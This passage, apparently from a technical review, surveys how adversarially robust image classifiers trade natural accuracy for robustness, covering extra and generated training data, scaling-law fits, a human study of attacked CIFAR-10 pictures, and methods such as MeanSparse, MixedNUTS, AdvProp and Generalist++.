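The average gap on ImageNet is 8.5 points, but it isn't directly comparable to the CIFAR-10 gap because the ImageNet track uses half the bound, 4/255. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, halving ε from 8/255 raised natural accuracy by seven points, so the ImageNet gap would probably be a good deal wider at 8/255.

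Newer robust models give up less natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their mean natural accuracy was 84.56% for models published in 2020, 93.16% for 2023 and 91.42% for 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from training on more images.

### More pictures, real and generated

Collecting pictures costs less than labelling them, so Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had a classifier do the labelling. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled pictures, used it to label 500,000 more from a large collection of web images, and then ran adversarial training on both sets together. Some of the new labels were wrong, but enough were right for the extra pictures to help.

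The WRN-28-10 from "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" reached 89.69% natural accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The released TRADES network, a WRN-34-10 trained without extra data, reached 84.92% and 53.08%. These gains of about five and six points clearly improve the trade-off, by much more than any change to the training attack has on CIFAR-10.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang and colleagues used generated pictures instead. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. If you tell it which class to draw, you already know the picture's label. Their WRN-70-16 has 93.26% natural accuracy, according to Amini and colleagues, and 70.69% robust accuracy, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and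 colleagues, 2024).

Generated pictures help even though the generator learned from CIFAR-10, and one likely reason is that they make memorising harder. With Yang and colleagues' standard adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures. Amini and colleagues tested the WRN-70-16 with AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack and got 94.69% on training pictures and 73.45% on test pictures, a gap of 21 points. Its natural accuracy was 6 points lower on test pictures, compared with 16 for Yang and colleagues' older network.

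### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the remaining errors would disappear with bigger networks and more generated pictures. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, with almost every picture appearing only once. They also varied the quality of the pictures by using different generators and numbers of diffusion steps. Then they fitted a formula for the test loss:

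$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss from too small a network, and the second is the loss from too few pictures. *E′* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and pictures. *B′* and *E′* depend on a measure of picture quality called FID, which is zero when the statistics of generated pictures match those of real ones.

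According to the fit, the best way to use more compute is to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the network would be about 3.0 times as large and would train on 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, Zekai Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training set, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller one on more images with the same amount of compute. They also trained a network on generated images alone, and a larger one with more compute than anyone had used before.

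| Network | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Zekai Wang and colleagues, 267 million parameters | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8, same computing, 79 million parameters | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Generated pictures only | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| WRN-94-16, 500 million training samples | 93.68% | 73.71% |

From the first row of the table to the last, robust accuracy rises by three points and natural accuracy by only 0.4. Extra computing at this scale has mostly improved robustness, and natural accuracy is still below that of naturally trained models.

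With unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. Because this is a huge extrapolation and the fitted loss combines natural and attacked pictures, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ceiling. There is better evidence that progress slows before reaching it.

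### Attacked pictures that fool people too

Because of the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled all of them, and the three people then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, the people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked pictures, even though no colour value had changed by more than 8 levels. If they had labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

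Bartoldson and colleagues count a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had created a fairly clear picture of something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the labellers' 96.46%.

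A bound of 8/255 therefore doesn't always preserve the true label, although most of this literature assumes it does. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured don't rule this out, because an altered image of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any particular photograph of a deer. The human study is small, though, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them.

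Invalid test pictures, whose labels no longer fit after the attack, lower robust accuracy but don't affect natural accuracy. In preliminary results, however, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also create invalid pictures. Learning from these could make a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Attacks that stop early would presumably create fewer invalid pictures, which may be another reason friendly training raises natural accuracy.

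### MeanSparse

MeanSparse raises robust accuracy without any further training. Amini and colleagues freeze an adversarially trained network and run the training set through it once. For each channel, which is one of the many grids of values that a layer produces, they record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Just before each activation function, they then insert this rule:

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

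If a channel has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and α is 0.2, the rule replaces every value between 0.10 and 0.30 with 0.20 and leaves the others unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them.

On the WRN-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, the rule raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered natural accuracy from 93.68% to 93.63%. The gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were 2.1 and 2.6 points, again with almost no change in natural accuracy. The effect depends on α. On another leading CIFAR-10 network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack by 0.9 points, while α = 0.5 lowered it by 1.5 points and natural accuracy by 0.9 points.

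These gains may be overstated, because the rule is flat around the mean and so can hide gradients from an attack, much as CAT's rounding does. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, but report that it also helps against attacks that don't use them, and that attacks designed for it reduce robust accuracy only slightly. Those results are reassuring, but the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse is still the safer number. MeanSparse also doesn't recover any of the lost natural accuracy.

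### Mixing a natural and a robust network

Another approach is to keep both kinds of network and combine their answers. Bai and colleagues (2024) do this in *MixedNUTS*. In its simplest form, the combined probability of each label is

$$p=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{natural}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}.$$

Suppose α = 0.6 and someone attacks a picture of a cat, with "dog" as the only other label. The natural network is completely fooled and gives "cat" a probability of 0.01. The robust network gives it 0.70. The mixture gives 0.42, which is wrong. In the worst case, the natural network puts all its probability on "dog", and the mixture is then right only if

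$$p_{\text{robust}}(\text{cat})-p_{\text{robust}}(\text{dog})>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.6 the right-hand side is 0.67, and the robust network's lead is only 0.40.

Bai and colleagues noticed that robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. They therefore transform the robust network's logits to exaggerate its confidence before mixing. Their transformation is nonlinear, but multiplying the logits by three illustrates the idea. This raises the robust network's 0.70 to 0.93, so its lead becomes 0.85 and no answer from the natural network can overturn it. If the robust network narrowly misclassifies an unaltered picture of a cat, giving "cat" a probability of 0.45, the multiplication lowers that probability only to 0.35. If the natural network gives "cat" 0.99, the mixture gives it 0.61 and classifies the picture correctly.

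Bai and colleagues reported that their mixed classifier, *MixedNUTS*, gained 7.86 points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 over the robust network alone and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an earlier mixed classifier from the same group, which uses adaptive smoothing, has 95.23% natural accuracy and 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to HyperAI. Bunzel credits *MixedNUTS* with the smallest gap to the best natural network on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 4.27 points, but that gap also implies a natural accuracy of 95.23%, so he may have meant the earlier method.

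A natural accuracy of 95.23% is only 0.11 points below the proxy reference for a single Wide ResNet. The natural network inside the mixture would be a fairer comparison, since you could use it alone. Running two networks also takes more computing than running one. Still, mixing loses much less robustness per point of natural accuracy gained than friendly training did in Pang and colleagues' retest, where each point gained reduced robustness by at least half a point.

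### Adversarial examples that raise natural accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie and colleagues used adversarial examples to improve natural accuracy rather than robustness. Their method, AdvProp, trains one network on both natural and adversarially altered pictures, with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind. If a channel's values averaged 0.2 on natural pictures and 0.6 on altered ones, shared normalisation would subtract 0.4 from both, which is the wrong average for each. Separate layers subtract the correct average from each kind, while the network's other weights still learn from both.

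After training, Xie and colleagues discard the normalisation layers for adversarial examples and keep only those for natural pictures. With this method, EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network, gained about 0.7 points of natural accuracy over ordinary training. So learning from adversarial examples doesn't have to reduce natural accuracy, and some of the usual loss may come from using the same normalisation for both kinds of picture.

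However, AdvProp improves natural accuracy by dropping the robustness requirement that lowered it, and the finished network isn't robust in the sense used here. It runs only on the layers that never handled an attacked picture, so there is little reason to expect much robustness at bounds such as 4/255.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, also separate the two tasks but end up with a single network. They train two copies, one on natural pictures and one on attacked pictures, and after every update they move a third set of weights slightly towards a blend of the two:

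$$\theta_{\text{g}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{g}}+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{nat}}\big).$$

From epoch 75 of 120, they periodically copy the third set back into both networks, which keeps the two from drifting too far apart. The third set is the final model. The tables in *Generalist++* include friendly training, so they also provide a recent retest of it. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

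| Method | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, natural | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Half natural loss, half adversarial loss | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| Friendly training | 87.72% | 43.14% | 89.65% | 44.73% |
| Generalist, natural and ℓ∞ | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

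Friendly training shows the same pattern as in 2020. Its natural accuracy is two to three points higher, and its robust accuracy is a little over one point lower. On CIFAR-100, it lost about four points of robust accuracy on both networks.

Generalist improved both measures. The method in the second row trains one network on the combined losses of the same two tasks, and it did much worse, so blending weights seems to work better than blending losses. But Generalist's blend is also a running average of weights, and in *FastAT Benchmark* such averaging alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by six points. The baselines are also weak, since Pang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than Generalist's. The result with the larger network is more convincing because it also beats Pang and colleagues' standard WRN-34-10 on both measures. On ImageNet, the gains over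 standard adversarial training with ResNet-50 shrank to 1.5 and 0.9 points.

*Robust Alignment* builds on the finding that weaker attacks on boundary samples barely affect robustness. Wang and colleagues give these samples a small, fixed perturbation and add a second term to the loss. To compute this term, they make two randomly altered copies of a picture, such as different crops, and attack each one. The term penalizes any difference between the network's output for a blend of the attacked copies and the same blend of its outputs for the copies before the attack. This is meant to make the network's output change gradually across the region between the copies.

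The method slightly outperformed standard adversarial training with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising natural accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. With WRN-28-10, natural accuracy was 87.54%, practically the same as the baseline's 87.49%, and AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The main tables include no naturally trained network for comparison, but 87.54% is about eight and a half points below Bunzel's reference for WRN-28-10.

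Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, report results for the same network before and after adversarial training. They ran one epoch of adversarial training on ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, to see which weights received the largest gradients. The top 5% of weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. They then trained only a selected few per cent of the weights and froze the rest, aiming to preserve what the network had learned in pretraining.

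| ViT-B | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 96.26% | 0.00% | 86.10% | 0.00% |
| All weights trained | 85.04% | 41.16% | 64.14% | 22.58% |
| Selected weights trained | 82.55% | 41.61% | 62.60% | 21.80% |

Training under 4% of the weights gave nearly the same robustness as training all of them. The weights had to be chosen well, because training a random 5% gave only 52.32% natural accuracy. Even with well-chosen weights, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.7 points, compared with 11.2 when training all the weights. The method did best when combined with TRADES, reaching 87.00% natural and 41.04% robust accuracy. That natural accuracy is slightly higher than training every weight with TRADES gave, but more than nine points below the network's starting point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge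 that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.
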